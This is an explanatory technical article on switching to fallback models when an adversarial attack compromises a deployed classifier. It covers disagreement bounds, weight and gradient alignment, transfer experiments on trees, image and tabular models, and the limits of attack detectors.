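Before an attack, a defender can measure disagreement between models only on clean data, where the models' accuracy limits how often they can disagree. When two models disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Models with error rates of 5% and 6% differ on at most 11% of clean inputs, while models with error rates of 33% and 34% can differ on up to 67%.

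Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved that a competing model can disagree with the best model on at most 2e + ε of the data, where e is the best model's error and ε is the tolerance. Their example that reaches this limit has 100 points and four linear classifiers, each wrong on 25 points, and any two of the classifiers disagree on 50. On the COMPAS rearrest dataset, they found a linear model only 1% less accurate than the best that gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model gave a different prediction from the best model. A defender with several fallbacks can draw on that wider variety, but any single switch changes only the predictions on which the chosen fallback differs.

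The limit does not apply to attacked inputs, so switching can help even on tasks where models are very accurate. If an attack fools the model with error 0.05 on every input but changes no prediction of the model with error 0.06, the second model's error is still 0.06, and the two now disagree on 94% of inputs. A fallback model of any type has the same error under attack as on clean data if, for example, it ignores every feature that the attacker altered.

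An attack on one model can leave another accurate even when the two agree on all clean data. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that make the same predictions on the training data but rely on different features. Hsu and colleagues found that, on the Adult and Bank datasets, some trees that agreed with the attacked tree on all clean data still did well on the adversarial examples.

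Two models may disagree about many borderline applicants but still make the same mistake when someone overstates income. In their tree experiments, Hsu and colleagues use disagreement on clean data, which they call a proxy, because it does not depend on any particular attack. This is a reasonable way to choose a varied pool of models in advance, but once the defender has examples of the actual attack, disagreement on those examples is more informative.

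### What the angle between linear models determines

For linear models, an attack's effect on the fallback has an exact formula. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum, wᵀx. If the correct label is y, the margin is y·wᵀx. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the input's distance from the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. Hsu and colleagues consider any loss φ (phi) that falls as the margin rises.

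Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of η and knows the deployed model's weights ŵ. The change that lowers the deployed model's margin most is

δ = −η y ŵ/‖ŵ‖,

which uses the whole budget to move the input straight towards the wrong side of the boundary. For a fallback with weights w, the margin on the altered input is

y wᵀ(x + δ) = y wᵀx − η y² (wᵀŵ)/‖ŵ‖ = y wᵀx − η ‖w‖ cos(w, ŵ).

The last step uses y² = 1 and the definition of the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Averaging the loss over all n rows gives Theorem 5.1:

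L_S′(w) = (1/n) Σ φ(yᵢ wᵀxᵢ − η ‖w‖ cos(w, ŵ)).

The attack lowers all the fallback's margins by the same amount, which depends on the cosine of the angle between the two models' weight vectors. The attack has its full effect when the vectors point the same way (cosine 1) and no effect when they are at right angles (cosine 0). If the cosine is negative, the attack increases the fallback's margins, which makes its correct predictions safer.

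Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that a correctly classified input stays correctly classified if its distance from the fallback's boundary is more than η cos(w, ŵ). Suppose the attack budget η is 0.5 and the input is 0.3 from the boundary. If the cosine is 0.9, the attack moves the input 0.45 towards the boundary, so the fallback misclassifies it. If the cosine is 0.1, the attack moves the input only 0.05, and the prediction stays correct.

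Corollary 5.2 applies the theorem to the exponential loss, e raised to minus the margin. If w has length 1, lowering every margin by η cos(w, ŵ) multiplies every row's loss by the same factor, so

L_S′(w) = e^(η cos(w, ŵ)) · L_S(w).

At η = 1, the deployed model's loss grows 2.72-fold. A fallback's loss grows 2.46-fold at cosine 0.9 but only 1.11-fold at cosine 0.1, so a larger angle means less damage to the fallback. Hsu and colleagues write in the sentence before the corollary that the loss should increase faster as the angle grows, but their theorem and proof show the reverse.

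The corollary compares growth in loss, so a fallback that starts with a higher loss may still be the worse choice under a weak attack. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the fallback at cosine 0.9 has a clean loss of 0.50 and the one at cosine 0.1 has a clean loss of 0.60. At η = 1, their losses are about 1.23 and 0.66. The fallback at cosine 0.9, which is closer to the deployed model, has the lower loss only at budgets below about 0.23.

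Corollary 5.3 states that such a reversal always happens once the attack budget η is large enough. Of two weight vectors of length 1, the one with the larger cosine then has the higher loss. The original margins are fixed, but the gap between the two models' margin reductions equals η times the difference in their cosines, so it grows without limit as η increases. Because the dataset is finite, a large enough η gives the model with the larger cosine the smaller margin on every row, and hence the higher loss.

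This result ranks the fallbacks but doesn't guarantee that either is accurate. If the cosine is positive, however small, a large enough budget makes a model misclassify everything. The corollary also requires a loss that keeps rising as margins fall, whereas the share of errors stops rising once every prediction is wrong. The useful cases have intermediate budgets, where η exceeds the deployed model's typical distances but η cos(w, ŵ) is smaller than the fallback's typical distances.

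Hsu and colleagues checked whether small neural networks behave similarly. They attacked the best network with increasing budgets and each time picked the network in the pool with the lowest loss on the attacked data. As the budget grew, the networks they picked agreed less with the original on clean data, consistent with the linear theory.

### When accurate models can be at right angles

A fallback model with weights orthogonal to the deployed model's is useful only if it is also accurate. Such a model can exist when features are redundant. Suppose two features are both +1 for everyone who repays and −1 for everyone who defaults. Model A has weights (1, 0) and uses only the first feature, while model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the second. Both are perfectly accurate, although the cosine between their weights is 0. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.5 per person can flip the sign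 of everyone's first feature, for example by moving a repayer's from 1 to −0.5. Model A then misclassifies everyone, but model B remains perfectly accurate because its feature hasn't changed.

The result changes if the deployed model, C, uses both features equally, with weights (0.71, 0.71). The best attack on C splits the budget and moves each feature by about 1.06, so both of a repayer's features become −0.06, and models A, B and C are all wrong. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes the same asymmetry in a thought experiment. Attacks do not transfer between two models trained on separate sets of features, but an attack on a model that uses all the features should fool both.

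Reserving one of the redundant features for a fallback therefore makes the first attack easier, but that attack then does not affect the fallback. Model A fails once the budget exceeds 1, while model C fails only above about 1.41.

On some tasks, an attack on one model is less likely to leave another accurate. Tramèr and colleagues studied the direction from the average input of one class to the average input of the other. When they trained linear and quadratic models to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, every accurate model gave substantial weight to this direction. An attacker can compute it from data alone. Shifting the images along it by an L2 distance of 4 cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network, a type designed for images.

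A fallback model cannot be at right angles to the attacked model if both have a cosine above 0.71 with the direction between the class averages. Models A and B, which are at right angles, are exactly at this limit. If both cosines are 0.9, the cosine between the two models is at least 0.62, so an attack on one has at least 62% of its full effect on the other.

Models can still have separate weaknesses when they use the same features in different ways. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model cannot use this pattern. Before the alteration, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two types of model. Afterwards, a small change could still fool each model, but the change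 that fooled one did not fool the other. Fooling both required combining the two changes. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

Switching models helps very little if their decision boundaries are parallel. Suppose both models compute the same score, but the deployed model approves applicants above 0.50 and the fallback approves those above 0.55. They disagree about everyone between the two cut-offs, yet the same change moves an applicant towards the wrong side of both. If an attack can shift any score by 0.20, the deployed model fails on defaulters who score above 0.30 and repayers who score below 0.70. The fallback fails on defaulters above 0.35 and repayers below 0.75, so switching protects against defaulters between 0.30 and 0.35 but loses repayers between 0.70 and 0.75. Hsu and colleagues warn that a pool whose models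 differ only by parallel shifts will probably not contain a robust one.

The angle between the models' weights is the right measure of transfer only for an L2 budget. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can move every feature by the full η, including features that matter little to the deployed model. For example, if the deployed model has weights (0.99, 0.14) and the fallback has weights (0.14, 0.99), their cosine is 0.28, so an L2 attack on the deployed model reduces the fallback's margin by 28% as much as the deployed model's. The best L∞ attack lowers both features of a repayer by η and reduces each model's margin by 1.13η, so it transfers completely. A defender who expects many small changes at once should therefore check that the weights differ in sign, or that the fallback gives no weight to the features an attacker can alter.

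### Gradient alignment and smoothness

Neural networks have no single weight vector to compare, but near any given input they behave roughly like linear models. The gradient of the loss at that input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes the place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to estimate how much an attack on one model raises the loss of another. An L2 attacker moves the input by η along the gradient of the attacked model, and the loss of the other model, here the fallback, rises by approximately

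η × (size of the fallback's gradient) × (cosine between the two gradients).

For linear models, the cosine between the gradients equals cos(w, ŵ), so this agrees with Theorem 5.1. If the attack budget is 0.1, the fallback's gradient has size 5 and the cosine is 0.2, the transferred attack raises the fallback's loss by about 0.1. An attack aimed directly at the fallback would raise it by about 0.5. A fallback can therefore resist a transferred attack if its gradient is small or points in a different direction from the attacked model's. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, tends to make gradients smaller. They caution against comparing gradient sizes between different types of model.

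They also point out that the formula ignores how irregular a model's loss is. A complex model's loss can have many irregular peaks that would shift if the model were retrained on a fresh sample of data, so an attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail on other models. Simpler models have more stable losses, so attacks on them usually transfer better. Defenders therefore face a dilemma, because a simple deployed model is often harder to fool, but an attack that does fool it is more likely to fool the fallback too.

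Later papers measure alignment in slightly different ways. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) averages the cosine over a set of test images. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence that passes inputs through different filters, uses the square of the cosine. Squaring removes the sign, so gradients that point in opposite directions count as fully aligned, even though a small attack along one would lower the other model's loss. TRS training penalises the absolute value of the cosine because rewarding opposite gradients would produce models that contradict each other rather than merely differ.

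Comparing two models' gradients at the original input is not enough to tell whether an attack will transfer, because the gradients may change as the attacker alters the input within the allowed limit. In principle, two jagged decision boundaries can nearly coincide and still be at right angles almost everywhere. An attack that crosses one then crosses the other, even though the gradients look unrelated. *TRS* therefore adds a condition on smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance the input moves, so a lower β means a smoother model.

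For an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, the paper proves that the probability of transfer is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ_min − ηB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βη²),

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ (xi) are the average clean losses of the two models, B is a limit on the size of their gradients, and S is the largest cosine between their gradients at any input. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. An invented example with ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.05, ℓ_min = 4, B = 5 and η = 0.2 gives these upper limits on transfer:

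| | Gradients at right angles (S = 0) | Gradients aligned (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth models (β = 2) | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Less smooth models (β = 40) | 14.4% | 25.0% |

Smoothness matters more than alignment in this example, partly because the limit covers every change within the budget, including one aimed at both models at once. The expression √((1 + S)/2) is the cosine of the angle between either gradient and the direction halfway between them. For gradients at right angles it is 0.71, so one change can have 71% of the effect on each model that it would have if aimed at that model alone, just as the attack on model C fooled models A and B. An attacker who has seen only the deployed model would not normally choose the halfway direction, so the limit is pessimistic for a first switch.

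In practice, the limit is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating probabilities. An accurate model has almost no loss on inputs whose true label is the one the attacker chose, so ℓ_min is close to zero and the denominator is negative unless one excludes those inputs. A companion result gives a minimum probability of transfer, which rises as the gradients become more aligned. The gap between the minimum and the maximum narrows as the models become smoother, so gradient alignment predicts transfer best for smooth models. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates the upper limit with a separate smoothness and gradient size for each model, which lets a defender see how a smoother fallback helps even if the deployed model stays the same.

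The experiments in *TRS* support the emphasis on smoothness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ensembles trained only to have dissimilar gradients had 0.0% accuracy under a standard multi-step attack with an L∞ budget of 0.01. Adding a penalty on large gradients at the training images raised this to 15.7%. The full method, which penalises large gradients throughout a small region around each image, reached 50.5%. These attacks targeted whole ensembles, so the figures do not measure how well one member would do as a fallback after an attack on another.

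The gradient theory does not apply directly to decision trees, because a tree's prediction stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and carries no information about attacks. The disagreement inequality still holds, and a defender can read a small tree to see which features and thresholds it uses. A fallback tree that tests income at a slightly higher threshold is like the parallel boundary, since a slightly larger lie about income gets past it. Lying about income has no effect on a tree that never tests it.

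## What experiments show about attacks carrying over to fallback models

How well switching works depends on how much the attacked model and its fallback have in common. The most extensive tests of the defence used small decision trees, and the results are mostly encouraging. The evidence on neural networks is more mixed.

### Decision trees

Hsu and colleagues tested trees from their six large Rashomon sets, one for each dataset: Adult (predicting income), Bank (responses to a bank's marketing), COMPAS, Credit (credit card default), Diabetes and FICO. On each dataset they attacked only the best tree, with full knowledge of it and an L∞ budget of 0.1. A change of 0.1 cannot flip a yes-or-no feature, so the attack presumably altered the original numbers, such as income, before they were converted into yes-or-no features. They then scored the other trees on the altered rows.

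Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data were usually more accurate on the adversarial examples. Spearman's rank correlation between disagreement and adversarial accuracy was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on COMPAS, Credit, Diabetes and FICO, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. All the trees had nearly the same clean accuracy, so switching to a very different one barely reduced it. But a rank correlation does not measure how much accuracy a switch restores. It could be just as high if the most different trees reached 30% accuracy under attack as if they reached 65%.

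The correlation was weaker on Adult and Bank. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the trees for these datasets may not be diverse enough, possibly because of how the data are distributed. If every tree disagrees with the best one on only a few rows, small differences in disagreement are a poor guide to which features the trees use. Bank had the largest Rashomon set of the six datasets and Diabetes the smallest, so a shortage of trees does not explain the weaker correlation. The Adult and Bank trees that resisted the attack despite agreeing with the best tree on all clean data also weaken the correlation, but they make excellent fallbacks.

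Switching can therefore work on Bank even though disagreement is a poor guide to the right fallback there. In a separate test, Hsu and colleagues let the attacker flip one yes-or-no feature per row. They drew pools of different sizes from each Rashomon set, choosing trees spaced evenly by disagreement, and recorded the accuracy of the best tree in each pool. Larger pools contained better fallbacks, and on Bank a fairly small pool provided most of the benefit.

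The fallback is still easy to fool once an attacker targets it. Direct attacks lowered the accuracy of all but one of the near-optimal trees by at least 60 percentage points. Good models for FICO, one of the three datasets in that test, are right about 70–74% of the time, so a loss of that size leaves a tree with an accuracy of 14% or less. An attacker who learns which tree has taken over, or who builds one attack against several trees at once, may be able to do similar damage again. Switching trees delays the attacker, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the attacker can learn about the new tree.

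### Small networks and the best model in the pool

Hsu and colleagues also tested small neural networks on three datasets of irises, wheat seeds and wines. They attacked a reference network with the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and shifts every feature by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. They then found the network in the pool that was most accurate on the altered rows, repeating this 20 times for each pool size. Larger pools generally contained more accurate fallbacks. On the seeds data, a pool of only two networks improved accuracy greatly, but the gains varied between datasets.

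The attack budget was 0.5, which is half of a feature's range if the features run from 0 to 1, as they do in the related tests on irises and seeds. A change that large could make one iris species' measurements look like another's, so the original label is then doubtful. The datasets are also small, with at most 210 rows each.

These results are for the best network in the pool, and finding it required the true labels of the attacked inputs. The test with evenly spaced trees also used true labels to choose the best model, as did the experiment in which Hsu and colleagues picked the network with the lowest loss as the attack grew stronger. A defender often lacks those labels during an attack. A lender, for example, may not learn for months or years whether an applicant will repay.

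Adding models to a pool can't lower the accuracy of its best member, so part of the benefit of larger pools is automatic. Suppose each fallback's adversarial accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 80%. A randomly chosen fallback averages 50% whatever the pool size, but the best of two averages 60% and the best of nine averages 74%. The best-of-pool results show that a good fallback often exists, but a defender who can't identify it should expect accuracy closer to the average. The correlations for the trees avoid this problem because they cover whole Rashomon sets.

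### Ten image models with a shared backbone

The results of the test on images are also averages. Hsu and colleagues used ten of the concept bottleneck models that Feng and colleagues had trained on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. They attacked each model in turn and ran all ten on the resulting images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps that raise the model's loss, while keeping the total change within a set limit. They used ten steps and an L∞ limit of 8/255, meaning that no pixel value could change by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255.

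| | Correct animal | Correct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All models, unaltered images | 97.27% | 99.03% |
| Attacked model | 43.95% | 85.62% |
| The other nine models, on average | 61.68% | 90.47% |

The attack lowered the targeted model's accuracy in recognising animals from 97.27% to 43.95%, a loss of 53.32 percentage points. Switching to one of the other models raised accuracy to 61.68% on average, recovering 17.73 points. About two-thirds of the loss therefore remained, although Hsu and colleagues describe the adversarial examples as transferring poorly.

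All ten models share a frozen backbone, which probably explains much of this, because a change to the image that corrupts the backbone's features is likely to mislead every model that relies on them. This makes the experiment a harsh test of switching in general, but a realistic one for organisations that adapt one pretrained network many times to save money.

The attack was fairly weak. An undefended image classifier rarely keeps 44% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of it and a budget of 8/255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a ten-step attack with half that budget fooled a standard image network, ResNet-50, on all 500 images. The small number of steps may therefore not be the only reason the attack was weak. The structure of the concept models may also have made their gradients less useful to the attacker.

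A stronger attack could raise or lower the share of lost accuracy that switching recovers. If it reduced the targeted model's accuracy to zero and left the other models at 61.68%, switching would recover 63% of the loss. If it also reduced the other models to 30%, switching would recover 31%.

### Why networks trained on the same data share weaknesses

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed the non-robust features hypothesis, an influential explanation for the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had observed in 2013. Under this hypothesis, classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can disturb. Models that learn from the same data are likely to find the same patterns. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several other explanations, including one in which the inputs that fool a model form large connected regions that partly overlap with those of other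 models. A fallback would then resist only the adversarial examples outside the overlap.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of adversarial vulnerability based on how networks store information. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it cannot store them all as directions at right angles to each other. Evidence for one concept then counts slightly for or against others. An attacker can exploit this interference by combining many small changes that seem unrelated to the correct label.

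They tested the idea on small artificial networks, one of which compressed evidence about seven classes into two internal numbers. Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_j and w_k be the directions for the correct class and the class the attacker wants. The most effective small change to the input is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Rotating all the directions together does not affect this change, because it depends only on the directions' lengths and the angles between them. Two networks that arrange the classes the same way therefore have the same weaknesses, even if their weights look completely different.

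The data determined whether networks with different random seeds arranged the classes the same way. When evidence for each class appeared independently, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

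Photographs have strong structure of this kind, since cats and dogs share many visual features. Stevinson and colleagues found that interference patterns between classes in image classifiers were very similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Changing only the random seed may therefore give an image classifier few new weaknesses, although similar interference does not guarantee that attacks will transfer.

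If the weakness comes from brittle patterns in the data, any model that uses those patterns is exposed, and the fallback needs to use different ones. If it comes from how a network stores its features, a fallback could safely use the same features by storing them differently. Both explanations predict that retraining a model on the same data may not be enough to produce a safe fallback.

### Transfer across seeds, architectures and training data

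The closest measurement of how much a new seed helps comes from computer security. Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests attacks on versions of Magika trained with different seeds, which changed their initial weights and the order of their training data. An attack that changed ten bytes and was built against one version fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for an attack with direct access to the target. A 35% success rate may still be enough for someone who can send malware repeatedly. Changing the network's architecture as well reduced transfer further.

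Deepfake detectors classify images of faces as authentic or manipulated. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 of them, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then altered 2,000 manipulated images to fool each detector, with the same budget of 8/255 as in the AwA2 test. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for changes that still work after the image is slightly rotated, shifted or blurred by noise. Both attacks fooled the targeted detector almost every time, but on average only 7.2% of the AutoAttack examples and 19.5% of the CW-EOT examples fooled another detector.

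Attacks transferred more often between detectors that shared a measured property. The table gives the increase in percentage points, with the other measured properties held fixed.

| What the two detectors shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The same backbone design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| The same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| The same broad family of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

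The AwA2 models share all four properties and even the trained weights of the backbone, so their high transfer is expected given these results. The effect of pretraining is particularly relevant to pools of image models, because two organisations, or two teams in one company, may train their models separately but start from the same public network. Mamede and colleagues conclude that later training does not erase the weaknesses acquired in pretraining.

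These rates may overstate how well switching works, because many of the detectors were not near-optimal models for the same task. Some had learned to recognise swapped faces, for example, and others edited ones. The rates also average over single attacks, so they don't show what an attacker with many models could achieve. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any example built against a sufficiently different detector would fool the target. They excluded detectors that shared the target's backbone or were trained on all the manipulated images in the target's training set. On average, at least one example worked for 64.5% of images. This is an upper limit, since a real attacker would not know in advance which example to submit.

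The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of fallback. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measures how often seven attacks on ResNet-50 fool three networks with other architectures. The two attacks below are plain ten-step PGD and OPS, which is designed to carry over to other models and repeatedly transforms the image during the search.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Fooled the other networks, budget 4/255 | Fooled the other networks, budget 16/255 |
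|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| OPS | 14.3% | 71.9% |

Switching to a different architecture would have almost completely solved the problem against plain PGD, but it would have failed on most images against OPS with the larger budget. The paper cautions that a large change can degrade the image itself, so high transfer does not prove that the networks share a particular weakness. The reason matters little to a defender, because the fallback is wrong either way. Tests that use only plain PGD, like the one on AwA2, therefore may not show how well a fallback would withstand an attacker who expects the defender to switch.

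Transfer also depends on how the models were trained and on the direction of the switch. With a budget of 4/255, plain PGD examples built against a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. But examples built against an adversarially trained Swin-B with a budget of 16/255 fooled four standard networks 78.5% of the time on average. An adversarially trained model may therefore be a good fallback for a standard one, while the reverse switch can be a poor choice.

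A pool made up entirely of adversarially trained models has a similar drawback. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples built against such models are especially effective against other adversarially trained models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, plain PGD at 4/255 fooled four adversarially trained networks about 30% of the time when it targeted them directly and 5.8% of the time when it targeted one of the others. Transferred attacks therefore succeeded about a fifth as often as direct ones, compared with about 3% as often between the standard networks.

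*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on a model's input generally transfer to other models, whereas attacks on its internal activations work on another model only if the two represent information similarly. A dishonest applicant or a malware author can change only the input, so the second result offers a defender little reassurance.

### Transfer between types of tabular model

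Lenders and hospitals are more likely to use tabular models than image classifiers. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares nine types of model, which are two tree ensembles (random forest and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting) and seven neural networks. The models were about equally good at predicting loan outcomes, scoring 24 to 26 on a measure of overall quality with a maximum of 100, so they were near-optimal alternatives in the everyday sense, although they did not belong to a single model class. The table shows the percentage of the positive class that seven of the models still recognised after an attack on XGBoost and after an attack on a neural network called RLN.

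| Model | Unaltered data | After attack on XGBoost | After attack on RLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 39.2 | 7.8 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 37.0 | 5.5 |
| VIME | 67.1 | 50.7 | 7.9 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 51.1 | 14.1 |
| STG | 66.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 |

After the attack on XGBoost, switching to TabTransformer would have recovered about 71% of the loss, and switching to RLN about 35%. After the attack on RLN, most of the alternatives, including both tree ensembles, were nearly useless.

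STG stands out because neither attack affected it much. It also kept 52.6% when the attacker targeted it directly, so its advantage is mainly that it is hard to attack. A lender who knew this would deploy STG from the start and have less need to switch.

The contrast between the two attacks may be partly due to their methods. The attacker could use both a gradient method and a search against RLN, but only the search against XGBoost, which has no gradients. The search is designed to keep its changes small, and smaller changes are less likely to push an input across another model's decision boundary. An attacker who deliberately made larger changes against XGBoost might well fool more of the alternatives.

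The results also varied between datasets. The attack on RLN reduced VIME only from 92.5% to 86.6% on a dataset of phishing web addresses, whereas VIME had collapsed on the loan data. TabTransformer fell from 93.6% to 13.9%. A defender therefore cannot rely on transfer rates measured on a different dataset, even for the same types of model.

Two of the nine models are tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take the training rows as input along with each new case, so the rows can be changed while everything else stays the same. On the loan data, one of them, TabPFNv2, identified 59.6% of positive cases on unaltered data and 9.2% under direct attack. When the attack targeted a copy given a different sample of rows, TabPFNv2 identified 32.6%, so changing the rows reversed 46% of the drop. On the intensive-care data, the same change reversed only about 12%. Training each pool member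 on a different sample, as in bootstrapping, can therefore help, but the benefit varies.

### Which pools the evidence favours

The evidence for switching is most favourable for shallow decision trees, particularly when the Rashomon set includes trees that use different features. A large set takes little compute to find, the alternatives lose little accuracy on clean data, and a defender can read the trees to check what they have in common. However, the tests with one attacked tree only cover an attacker who was not preparing for a switch. Pools that mix several types of tabular model are also promising, but some pairs in such a pool will share nearly all their weaknesses.

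For image classifiers, the case for switching to a fallback model is reasonable if the networks differ in architecture, pretraining and training data, and if the attacker uses a small budget and targets only the deployed model. The case is weak for a set of adapters on one frozen backbone, which is unfortunately the least resource-intensive way to build a pool of large networks. Retraining the same network with a new seed probably falls in between, but the 35% transfer rate for Magika comes from a single small file classifier.

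Hsu and colleagues write in the conference abstract that when an attack compromises one model, others "often remain accurate". This fits the trees but overstates the accuracy of the AwA2 models, where the typical fallback was wrong on more than a third of the images.

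## Detecting an attack and choosing the replacement

A good fallback model is useful only once the defender knows something is wrong and has some basis for choosing that model. Evidence for both is often late or unreliable, and wrong decisions accumulate in the meantime.

If a lender makes 10,000 decisions a day, attackers alter 2% of the applications, and 80% of the altered ones succeed, the attack causes 160 wrong decisions a day.

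### Warning signs

The most direct warning is a fall in accuracy on cases with known outcomes. In the example, the attack lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Even if the lender could learn the outcomes of 1,000 random cases a day, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time would vary by about 1.1 points (one standard deviation) from day to day. The fall would probably take several days to detect, and a real lender waits far longer for outcomes.

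Overall accuracy can also hide the damage. In one test by Niewzwaag and colleagues, the DeepFool attack lowered a credit model's accuracy only from 82.6% to 79.5%. But the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.8% to 60.2%, while its accuracy on people who repaid did not change. A lender should therefore track errors separately for defaulters and for people who repay.

Complaints can reveal loans that were wrongly refused but not loans that were wrongly approved, because nobody complains about getting a loan they will not repay. Audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model on the organisation's behalf, don't have this bias. They can also expose a weakness before an attacker uses it, and the testers know the correct labels of the inputs they altered.

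A defender with a pool of models can also look for attacks without labels, by running a stored model on the same inputs as the deployed one, without acting on its predictions, and counting how often the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of ordinary applications and 70% of successful attacks. Disagreements would rise from about 1,000 a day to about 1,096, an increase of roughly three times the normal daily variation. Accurate models can disagree on only a small share of clean inputs, so the rise is easier to see on tasks where accuracy is high. An attack that fools both models would not cause a rise, but switching to the stored model would not help against it either. A change in the mix of applicants could cause a false alarm.

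### Detectors of unusual inputs

Other detectors examine each input separately. They may look for low confidence or unusual activity inside the network. Some moving target defences, such as Morphence-2.0, include a detector of this kind. If it caught every adversarial example, the defender could reject those inputs and would not need to switch models.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that such reliability is within reach. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector for attacks of size η could build an equally robust classifier for attacks of size η/2. The detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within η. The new classifier works as follows:

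1. Take an input that an attacker has moved by at most η/2 from x, and run the detector on it.
2. If the detector does not reject it, return the detector's label.
3. Otherwise, search within η/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within η/2 and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most η/2 + η/2 = η from x, so the detector must label it correctly. The search may take too much computation to give a useful classifier. But Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited mainly by a shortage of data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim of very robust detection therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim of very robust classification.

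Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector for CIFAR-10 photographs had a reported accuracy of 75% against attacks with an L2 budget of 2.9, counting rejected attacks as correctly handled. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Such results arose mainly because researchers had tested their detectors on fixed attacks, not on attackers trying to avoid detection.

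More recent detectors do better against adaptive attackers, but they still miss most attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check the classifier. This verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the correct label from attacks designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's chosen class.

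At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the verifier caught 39–47% of successful attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on three image datasets. Four older detectors caught between 0% and 2.4% when the attacker targeted them in the same way. Against an L2 attack, a type not used in its training, the verifier caught 62% on one dataset but under 3% on the other two. Without training on adaptive attacks, it missed 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10. An ordinary pool member is therefore unlikely to be a reliable check against an attacker who also targets it.

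Even a detector that misses most attacks may reveal an ongoing attack. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the lender's 10,000 daily inputs would normally set off about 500 alarms. If the detector caught 39% of the 160 successful attacks, the total would rise to about 554. An excess of that size on one day could be chance, but after three such days the combined excess would be more than four times the normal variation. This assumes a stable false-alarm rate, which may not hold if the population is changing. At the 3% detection rate, the attack would produce slightly fewer alarms than usual, because the detector would flag attacks less often than ordinary inputs.

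Switching models can disable a detector. Many detectors read the internal activity of one particular network, and the same activity may mean something different in the fallback. *GraphRectify* (2026) introduced a method for adapting a detector from one network to another. A defender should prepare and test a detector for each fallback in advance, or the new model may start running without protection.

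### Detectors of suspicious query sequences

An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers often needs thousands of attempts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used this fact in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A stateful detector stores past queries and raises an alarm when new ones are too similar to them.

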